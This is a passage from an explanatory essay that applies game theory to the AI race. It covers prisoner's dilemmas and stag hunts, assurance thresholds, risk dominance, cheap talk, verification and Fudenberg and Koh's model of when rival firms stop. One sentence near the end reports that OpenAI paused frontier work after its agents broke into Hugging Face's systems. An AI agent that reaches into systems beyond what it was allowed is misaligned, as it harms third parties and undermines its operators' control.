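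Tan's main remedy for the sprint is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 49% of it would eliminate the suicide region. Tan also proposes a penalty that only the leader would pay for an unsafe launch. A penalty of 90 would be enough to eliminate the region, but Tan proposes 180 so that the leader also takes account of the follower's losses. The leader would have to pay in advance, since nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that no company or state could post enough collateral to cover a catastrophe of that scale.

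Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race, because the cost of catastrophe cancels out. But if V is 30, a disaster that convinced both players that |D| was 150 instead of 90 would lower a lone launcher's payoff from 5 to −7, changing the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

Such a disaster could have the opposite effect on a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose V is 10 and a player puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 30%. It expects −1 if it launches and −27 if its rival does. Its belief that it is safer accounts for 18 of the 26-point difference, and this part grows as catastrophe gets worse. Tan sees this motive in the public statements of several heads of AI companies. Still, even this player would rather stop if it were confident that its rival had stopped, because it would then get 0 instead of −1.

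### A leader and a laggard

So far the racers have had equal chances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead. Each state chooses to race or to pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and none if a pausing state wins, because it has made its system completely safe. Pausing only slows a state's work, so a pausing state can still win. As in the basic model, survival depends only on the winner's system.

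A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. If the winner's advantage is complete, losing to a safe winner is worth 0. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is what the paper calls technological uncertainty. Racing against a pausing rival has the same effect on a state's chances as an extra lead of 0.15. For equal states with σ = 0.1, a lone racer wins 81.8% of the time and its pausing rival 18.2%.

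If both of these equal states pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls to 0.5 when C reaches 1.59, so pausing together is an equilibrium from that point on. Against a rival that races, a state expects 0.425 − 0.15C if it also races and 0.182 − 0.123C if it pauses. Pausing is better once C reaches about 8.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.59, a stag hunt between 1.59 and 8.9, and a harmony game above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call these worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

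In the running example, winning is 20 better than losing and doom is 80 worse than losing, so C is 4 and the two states are in the world of Trust. The payoffs, in the same units, are R = 0, T = −5.9, P = −13.5 and S = −16.2.

A harmony game is possible here because even one racer pausing alone makes everyone safer. When one of two equal racers pauses, it still wins 18% of the time, and its system is safe, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 12.3%. In the RAND model, a country that holds back alone gains no safety, because both countries lose c even if the careful one wins.

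Roussel and colleagues describe the mutual pause as a moratorium, but in their model it ends with one state holding a safe superintelligence, and no other outcome preserves the status quo either. The assumption that a pause removes all risk also favours pausing. If a state that paused and won still had a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, and pausing slowed it just as much, pausing together would be stable only if C were at least about 2.7.

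A gap between the states makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The next table shows how large C must be for each to pause, with σ = 0.1 and a complete winner's advantage.

| | Equal | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance if both choose alike | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | any C |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
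| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

A leader with an 88% chance of winning can raise it only to 97% by racing alone, a small gain for a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38%. With a lead of 0.2 and C = 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this fourth world Subversion.

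A wider gap between the states can secure a joint pause or prevent one. If C is 4, as in the running example, equal states face a stag hunt. Once the lead passes about 0.11, the leader pauses even against a racer. The laggard knows this and pauses too, so a moderate gap removes the need for trust. But once the lead passes about 0.33, the laggard races. Its chance of winning if both pause is then below 4%, and racing alone can roughly quadruple it. The laggard also wins too rarely to add much to its own risk of catastrophe. If C is above about 4.2, catastrophe is bad enough that the laggard won't race alone at any gap.

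Pausing also becomes easier when losing is less bad or luck matters more. For equal states, if losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ, which measures how much luck there is in the race, is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doesn't fit their model, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%. The effect of luck agrees with Polborn's result and with Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, where races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

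Roussel and colleagues think that the strategic space for a moratorium is still limited but growing, and they cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Most of this evidence shows that people are worried, which could reflect how likely they think catastrophe is as much as how bad they think it would be, and none of it shows how a government would weigh catastrophe against winning the race.

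### Whether the laggard should stop first

The forum post *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues that the laggard should stop first. A laggard that cannot win can at least try to lose to a safer winner. If the leader can see that the laggard has stopped, it has time to make its system safer without giving up its victory.

The argument requires that the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds and that the leader will not slow down enough to be overtaken. The laggard must also prefer life under the leader to an AI takeover and have nothing to gain from finishing second. The leader must be able to detect whether the laggard has resumed work and be sure of staying ahead if both resume.

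Suppose these conditions hold in the running example, with p at 20%, and that a pause by the leader would halve p. The pause would raise the laggard's payoff from −26 to −18 and the leader's from −10 to 0. Even if the laggard sees only a one in four chance that the leader will respond to its stopping by pausing, stopping raises the laggard's expected payoff by 2, and it loses nothing if the leader continues.

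The post's laggard has no chance of winning, whereas the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model always has some chance and can multiply it by racing. Whether it should race also depends on how the leader would respond. With a lead of 0.2 and C = 1, the laggard expects a payoff of 0.12 if both pause, 0.26 if it races while the leader stays paused, and −0.05 if both race. The leader would resume in response, so the laggard should pause. A leader that fears catastrophe more is easier to exploit. At C = 2, it would rather stay paused than add to the danger, so the laggard can race without provoking it.

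By May 2026 the post's author had largely abandoned the argument, reasoning that AI progress might be too abrupt for this exchange of moves and that a short pause seemed far from enough to solve alignment. The second reason makes a pause less useful but doesn't weaken the laggard's incentive, since under the post's conditions any reduction in risk is enough.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

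This evidence is weak. The result came from an exploratory analysis run after the planned tests had found no effect, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a shared catastrophe would harm everyone. A more consistent finding was that players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had.

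*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models rivalry between states, suggests that a laggard gambles on unsafe technology if the rivalry is fierce and it is close behind the leader. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

A leader can also offer the laggard an incentive to stop. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

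## Two equilibria and the problem of assurance

Two sides that would both keep a pact may still never start one. If both players in a stag hunt expect a race, both race, and their predictions come true. Expecting a stop would also have proved correct if both had done it. So the players may not stop even though stopping is an equilibrium.

### How much trust stopping needs

Suppose a side thinks its rival will stop with probability q. It expects qR + (1 − q)S if it stops and qT + (1 − q)P if it races. Stopping is at least as good when

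q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

R − T is what a side gains by stopping, rather than racing, when its rival stops. P − S is what it loses by stopping when its rival races. Solving for q gives the assurance threshold:

q* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In the running example with p at 20%, R − T is 10 and P − S is 8, so q* is 8/18, or 44%. A side that gives its rival a 60% chance of stopping expects −10.4 from stopping and −13.2 from racing, so it stops. At 30%, the figures are −18.2 and −15.6, so it races.

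If losing is worth −50 instead of −10, S falls to −58 and P to −34, while R and T stay the same. P − S is now 24 and q* is 24/34, or 71%, so the side that was 60% confident that its rival would stop now does better by racing.

| Probability of doom (p) | q* if losing is worth −10 | q* if losing is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 93% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
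| 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

A greater fear of losing raises the trust each side needs, but stopping still becomes an equilibrium at 10% in both columns. Even if defeat by the rival's aligned system were as bad as doom, q* at p = 20% would be 80%, so a side with more trust than that would still stop.

Two common arguments for racing against China affect different parts of this calculation. The claim that its government would use a victory to dominate everyone else is about L, and it raises q*. The claim that its government would cheat on an agreement is about q, and it is the only one of the two that inspections can address.

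### The safer bet

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it. In a stag hunt, mutual stopping payoff-dominates mutual racing because R > P. *Risk dominance* identifies the safer equilibrium for players who don't know which one the others will play. When both players have the same payoffs and two choices each, the risk-dominant choice is the best reply to a rival equally likely to make either choice, so stopping is risk-dominant when q* is below 50%.

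When L = −W, as in the running example, q* simplifies to (1 − p)W / (p|D|). It equals 50% when p = 2W / (2W + |D|) = 20/110, or about 18%. When p is between 10% and 18%, stopping is an equilibrium and both sides prefer it, but racing is the safer bet. If losing is worth −50, the upper end of this range rises to about 31%.

Harsanyi and Selten favored payoff dominance over risk dominance when the two conflict, because they thought rational players should expect each other to choose an equilibrium that is better for both. Harsanyi later changed his mind, and the theory he published in 1995 relied on risk dominance.

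### How a little doubt spreads

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium. They studied "global games", in which players are slightly unsure which game they are playing. Suppose that each side in the AI race privately estimates p, and that each estimate may be wrong by up to one percentage point in either direction.

A side whose estimate is below 10% races whether or not its rival stops. A side whose estimate is 10.1% would rather stop if its rival did, but stopping is worthwhile only if it is about 99% confident that the rival will stop too. There is a nearly even chance that the rival's estimate is below 10%, in which case the rival will race, so this side races as well.

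Both sides can work this out, so a side at 10.2% expects a rival at 10.1% or below to race. It again has a roughly even chance of facing such a rival, so it races too. The same argument then applies to slightly higher estimates, one small step at a time. At each step, the side with the lowest estimate not yet covered sees only about a 50% chance that its rival will stop, so it races as long as q* is above 50%. The argument holds up to about 18%, where racing stops being risk-dominant.

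If both sides estimate p at 15%, each knows that the true p is at least 14%, which makes the game a stag hunt. Each also knows that its rival's estimate is at least 13%, so the rival knows the game is a stag hunt too. They still race, because A may be unsure what B thinks A believes about B's estimate, and enough layers of this uncertainty lead back to a side whose estimate is below 10%.

A chain of reasoning can also run downwards, from values of p at which a side would stop whatever its rival did. The basic model has no such values below 100%, so doubt rules out stopping when p is below 18% but doesn't ensure it when p is higher. If the loser's uncontrolled system can also cause doom half the time, stopping is the best choice against any rival once p is above 22%. The two chains then meet at about 13%, and the sides race below that point and stop above it.

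This result depends on the doubt being private. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, among others, showed that both equilibria can return when players share public information that is precise enough compared with their private information, because each player then has a good idea of what the other has seen. Watching a dangerous test result together could therefore make it possible for both governments to stop, even if finding the same result separately and in secret would not.

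### Whether a promise to stop carries information

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the two sides may achieve nothing by talking. His example was a stag hunt with R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. Suppose one player promises to stop. If she means it, she wants to be believed, because she gets 9 if the other player stops and 0 if he races. If she plans to race, she still wants to be believed, because she gets 8 if he stops and 7 if he races. Since she would make the promise in either case, he learns nothing from hearing it.

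In the AI race too, a side gains if its promise to stop persuades the rival to stop, whether or not it means to keep the promise. With p at 20%, the gain is 26 for a side that means to stop and 8 for a side that means to race. The side that races gains because its chance of winning the race rises from 50% to 100%, while the risk of doom stays the same.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied in 1996 by distinguishing two properties of a promise. It is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed would want to keep it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants to be believed only when she means it. A promise to stop in Aumann's game is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would help a good deal in practice. A player who expects to be believed gets 9 by stopping and only 8 by racing, so it is unclear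 why she would be planning to race.

A player who says she will stop might still be planning to race, either because she doubts that she will be believed or because she made her choice before she spoke. In an experiment published in 2000, Gary Charness found that messages were effective when players sent them before choosing, and less so when they chose first. A company that has already paid for its next generation of data centres is closer to a player who chooses first.

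Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström gave another reply in 2004, with a model of an arms race in which each side almost certainly prefers mutual restraint, but has a small chance of being a side that arms whatever its rival does. Under some conditions, that small chance makes an arms race certain, through a chain of doubts like the one above. If the sides can first exchange free and unenforceable messages, there is also an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely, provided the chance that a side always arms is small enough. In the AI race, a side that puts p below 10% always races, so talks are more promising when such sides are known to be rare.

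### Coordination in the laboratory

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested the effect of communication in a 1992 experiment. Pairs of players chose between a safe option that paid 800 points whatever the partner did and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and 0 otherwise. The assurance threshold was 80%, meaning the risky option paid more on average only if the partner was more than 80% likely to choose it. Players changed partners every round. Without messages, almost every pair in the later rounds chose the safe option, and no pair reached the better outcome, in which both took the risk. That outcome was reached by 53% of pairs when one player could announce an intention and about 90% when both could.

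In theory, one announcement should have been enough, because a listener who believes it will take the risk and the speaker can count on that. But the speaker doesn't know whether the listener was convinced. When both players make announcements, each gets some assurance. Aumann's objection is weaker here than in the AI race, since a player who planned to take the safe option got 800 whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain by misleading the partner.

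John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed in 1990 how much group size matters. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7, representing effort, and earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher. Effort above that minimum was wasted. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

In groups of 14 to 16 people, 31% chose 7 in the first round and 2% chose 1. Within a few rounds the lowest number chosen in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players chose it. When the same two people played the game together in every round, more than four in five pairs settled on 7.

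The thresholds help to explain the difference. Choosing 7 rather than 1 gains a player $0.60 if everybody else chooses 7 and loses $0.60 if anybody else chooses 1, so the player needs to be at least 50% confident that everybody else will choose 7. That requires 50% confidence in a single partner, but about 95% confidence in each of 14 others who choose independently. An AI race with many developers could face the same problem.

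The pairs' success may not carry over to states. A player could choose 7, lose a few cents and try again, and partners who stayed together learned from these attempts. Players who kept changing partners had more mixed results. In the running example, a side that stops alone loses 8 compared with racing, and it may not get a second round.

Language models have now played similar games, which is relevant if governments or companies ask them for strategic advice. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including 317 stag hunts. Each model read verbal descriptions without explicit payoffs and played against itself. The models chose the jointly best action 57% of the time in stag hunts and 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas.

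| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to a player that pursues its own payoff and expects the best of its partner. The results for Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 are odd, because a player willing to cooperate when cheating pays should be at least as willing when it doesn't. The wording of the scenarios may have influenced these results more than the incentives did. The researchers checked only the order of the payoffs in each scenario. That order doesn't determine q*, so the results don't show whether the models followed risk dominance. Newer models have since replaced all of the models tested.

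Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player produced the largest improvement, raising the share of jointly best choices across all games by 31 percentage points. Exchanging messages also helped overall, but in chicken it raised mutual crashes from 6% to 26%. Models often went straight ahead when told that the other side would give way. Assurance can stop a race only when each player would rather stop if its rival does.

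### What the racers said in 2026

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a somewhat slower pace of AI development might be good but would require coordination. Amodei agreed that he would prefer more time. According to the forum's transcript, he said the obstacle was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two could work it out.

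On another panel, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and he replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The newsletter concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same label in July. But players in a stag hunt would also prefer to slow down together and be unwilling to do so alone. To tell the two games apart, the interviewer would have had to ask Hassabis whether he would resume development once everyone else had stopped.

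In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked in April what was stopping Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to pause, given their wealth, skill and professed fears. They would still need China's cooperation, and Grace also asked why that would be difficult to get. The question about the four is a good one if they all have the payoffs of a stag hunt. Knowing what people fear does not answer it, because someone can fear a disaster and still think the gamble worthwhile.

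In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

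The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. They may currently prefer the race to a stop, which makes the game a deadlock for them, but expect R to exceed P as the danger grows.

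John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A public letter has this advantage over private worries because each signatory can see who else has signed and that the others can see the same list, which leaves less room for the layered doubts of a global game. But the letter shows only that the signatories want tools, not who would use them.

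Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing improvement in AI capabilities in three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company. Then companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

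Amodei could be sincere even if Karpf is right. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader is more willing to pause than a laggard because the leader has less to gain from racing. A leader's support for slowing down is therefore poor evidence of whether the companies behind it would pause. The favourable responses from Altman and Musk would be better evidence, except that a laggard planning to race would also want the leader to slow down.

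*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that he thinks safe development is possible. He writes that the company would stop if it came to believe safe development was not possible. He therefore favours the careful race, which still has a winner, over the indefinite stop that is worth 0 in the running example, and support for pacing should not count as support for that stop.

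Governments have said less to suggest that they would stop. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place when he signed a White House accord with six technology companies in September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This suggests that he sees a large gap between W and L, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks doom is. In China, the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A reader who accepts that view will hear an American promise to slow down much as Aumann's listener would.

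Actions that set a lab back can reveal more about its intentions than promises can. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

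If a company accepts a six-week delay to fix its security, how much this should reassure a rival depends on how often companies that plan to race would do the same. Suppose the rival starts out 30% confident that the company would join a stop, and needs to be 44% confident to stop as well. If 90% of companies that would stop accept the delay, seeing it raises the rival's confidence to 44% only if fewer than about 48% of companies that would race accept it too. Many of them might, to fix their own security, so the delay may be good for safety but give rivals little evidence that the company would stop.

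### What verification adds

A stag hunt needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will cooperate. The hard part is "verification and assurance", as Papenhausen puts it in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Verification can supply evidence that does not depend on the rival's word. It also reduces the harm from misplaced trust, so each side needs less trust to cooperate.

Suppose inspectors catch a racing rival with probability d, early enough for the other side to resume and have an even chance of winning. A side that stops and is cheated then gets P with probability d, and S only if the inspectors miss the cheating. This multiplies P − S by (1 − d) in the formula:

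q* = (1 − d)(P − S) / ((1 − d)(P − S) + (R − T)).

| Chance of catching a racer in time | q* if losing is worth −10 | q* if losing is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 29% | 55% |
| 90% | 7% | 19% |

With p at 20% and inspectors who catch nine cheats in ten, a side can stop even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Imperfect inspection therefore helps a great deal in a stag hunt, and it helps most when a side dreads losing. The calculation assumes that inspectors catch the rival in time, not just eventually.

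Inspection has to work in both directions. If A can inspect B but B cannot inspect A, B may race out of fear, and A, knowing this, will race as well. Each side also has to know that the other trusts the inspectors. False alarms can also threaten a stop that both sides are keeping. If inspectors wrongly accuse each compliant side 10% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one false accusation is 19%.

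Amodei calls having evaluators inside companies the key step for verifying any commitment to pace development, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The White House accord also provides for outside auditors, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The auditors' task is to check whether a company's safeguards work, so a company could pass an audit while racing as fast as it can.

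Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and curbing dangerous research. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. The two governments have so far taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding quickly, but each government still decides what to report.

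Verification is not enough to stop a race if T exceeds R. With p at 5%, inspectors who confirmed that one side had stopped for good would only be telling the other that it could race unopposed.

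## Races in which stopping is final

In a one-shot stag hunt, each side chooses without knowing what its rival will do. When a race takes time, one side can stop first and let its rival see this. In the running example with p at 20%, suppose A stops for good and B finds out before making its own choice. B gets 0 by stopping and −10 by racing, so it stops. A can therefore count on 0, compared with −18 if both race. A doesn't need a promise from B, but it has to know B's payoffs and that B will act on them.

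*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology and decide when to stop. The race ends in every equilibrium if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both know that both are rational, and the danger eventually outgrows the profit from continuing. But it can end so late that a disaster has probably already happened.

### Profit against hazard

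The firms start with equally good technology and improve it at the same constant speed. Either can stop at any moment but can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh justify this assumption by saying that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much. A firm that has stopped still profits from the technology it has, earning more if that technology is better and less if its rival's is better.

Disaster strikes at a rate called the hazard, which depends on the frontier, the more advanced of the two firms' technologies. A hazard of 0.2, for example, means roughly a 2% chance of disaster in the next tenth of a unit of time. The hazard never falls while the frontier advances, and it drops to zero when the last firm stops. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

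Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and developing for another tenth of a unit of time would permanently raise the firm's profits by 8% but carry a 2% chance of disaster. The firm should continue, because the expected loss is 2% of the value of its future profits and the gain is 8%. It should stop once the hazard is at least as high as the proportional gain in profit. The discount rate does not affect this rule, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of future profits.

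### A floor and a ceiling

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set a floor and a ceiling on how far the frontier advances. The floor is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never advanced, would stop. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed that the rival would advance no further. A firm that believes this while its rival is still racing overestimates its future profits, but at the ceiling the hazard outweighs even the overestimated profits.

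The proof that neither firm passes the ceiling works backwards from the case where only one firm is still racing. If that firm reaches the ceiling, its rival has stopped for good at the same level or a lower one. The proportional gain from continuing is then no greater than the hazard, so the firm stops.

Suppose both firms are still racing when they reach the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees it, becomes the only racer and stops immediately, as just shown. The firm that stopped first then keeps its current profits with no further danger. Continuing past the ceiling would not be worthwhile even in the best case, where its rival stayed put. If the rival kept going too, that would lower the firm's profits and prolong the danger. Each firm therefore prefers to stop, and the frontier goes no further. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, with each firm that stops leading the next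 to stop.

The floor depends on the assumption that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from scaling. Under that assumption, the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The firms can't avoid this by stopping together below the floor, because either would do better by continuing alone once the other had stopped.

### A worked example

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms share a prize that grows with their technology, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. The proportional gain from scaling is

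prize growth + rivalry × the rival's share of the prize.

Rivalry measures how strongly the shares respond to a lead. In this example, prize growth is 0.3, rivalry is 1, and the hazard at time t is 0.2e^(0.4t). When the firms are level, each has half the prize and the gain from scaling is 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 at t = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5, which is the ceiling. A monopolist gains less from scaling because its rival's share is already small and still shrinking, so the monopolist stops earlier, at about t = 1.9.

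The next table shows what happens if one firm stops first and its rival then chooses its own best time to stop. Payoffs are present values at the start of the race, with a discount rate of 0.1 and an initial prize of 1 per unit of time.

| First firm stops at | Rival then stops at | First firm's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
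| 3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The first firm to stop gets more the longer it waits, so neither firm wants to stop before the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when stopping first at any earlier time gives a firm less than reaching the ceiling, both firms stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium. The frontier in this example therefore always ends at 3.5.

Both firms would have done better not to race, since each would then have had half the initial prize forever, worth 5. In the race game's notation, the choice at the start has T = 8.5, R = 5, P = 3.6 and S = 1.0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. As the hazard rises, a firm gains less by continuing after its rival has stopped. At the ceiling it gains nothing, and beyond the ceiling the firms would be in a stag hunt, which they can solve immediately because each can see the other stop.

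By the time the firms reach the ceiling, the accumulated hazard is 1.5, which gives a 78% chance of disaster. If the firms could bind themselves to a common stopping time, they would choose about 1.0, where the chance of disaster is 22% and each firm's payoff is 5.3. Rivalry accounts for the whole difference, because with rivalry at 0 the floor and the ceiling would both be 1.0.

Greater rivalry raises the ceiling, to 4.7 when rivalry is 2. But when rivalry is above about 1.8, the firms may stop at different times, both before the ceiling. One firm then accepts second place early because catching up would mean a longer and more dangerous race.

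A technology that is more dangerous from the start can be safer overall. If the initial hazard were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling would be 1.7, and firms that reached it would have a 63% chance of disaster instead of 78%. If the initial hazard were 0.8, they would stop immediately. A danger that grows slowly is worse, because firms are exposed to it for longer before it outweighs the profit from continuing.

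These firms also count a disaster only as the loss of their own future profits, while the basic model's players care much more about doom. A firm that considered a disaster four times as bad as losing its profits would weigh an initial hazard of 0.2 as if it were 0.8, and both firms would stop at the start. The example therefore describes companies that care mainly about profit better than it describes people who fear extinction.

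### When a stop takes time to notice

The proof of the ceiling requires the rival to respond to a stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. A rival that has heard nothing can't tell whether the other firm is still racing or has stopped.

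They illustrate this with a simpler race in which the hazard is always 1, so the average time to disaster is one unit. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate of 0.25 as its rival's advances. The discount rate is 0.1. Since the hazard exceeds the gain from scaling, each firm would stop immediately if it knew its rival had stopped.

If current profits are 1 per unit of time, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74. If the rival eventually learns of the stop, the payoff from stopping first lies between 0.74 and 10, depending on the average delay. With an average delay of 15 units of time, the payoff is 1.18, the same as racing forever.

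If the average delay is longer than 15 units, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. A firm that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop has no reason to stop first. Both firms stop in other equilibria, so slow news makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. If the average delay is shorter than 15 units, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium in this example.

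The limit of 15 units is surprisingly high, at 15 times the average time to disaster. With an average delay that long, the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster. Stopping first is still as good as racing because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. The limit is lower for a less dangerous technology. With a hazard of 0.6, for instance, racing forever becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 7 units.

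Even when firms learn of a rival's stop quickly, each would rather stop second. With an average delay of a tenth of a unit of time, a firm that stops first gets about 8.9, while one that waits until it hears of its rival's stop gets about 9.5. This makes the race a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. But while both wait, each loses about 7.5 per unit of time, so a firm loses more by waiting a tenth of a unit than it would gain by stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms detect a stop fast enough, and under some further conditions on profits and hazard, the frontier's average overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average delay.

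### A rival that may never stop

So far both firms have had *common knowledge* of rationality, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. Such a firm need not be irrational, since a firm whose leaders were convinced that the technology was harmless would behave the same way.

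Rational firms can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If they plan to stop together, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the average delay is 2 units and the other numbers are as before, a firm that waits for proof while its rational rival stops gets 5.45.

Stopping together is therefore a stag hunt with R = 10, T = 5.45, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74. The assurance threshold q* is about 9%, so a rational firm will keep to the agreed time if it thinks there is at least a 9% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping first requires more trust. A firm that stops first gets 3.24 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if it isn't, so it prefers this to racing for ever only if it thinks the chance that its rival is rational is above 17%.

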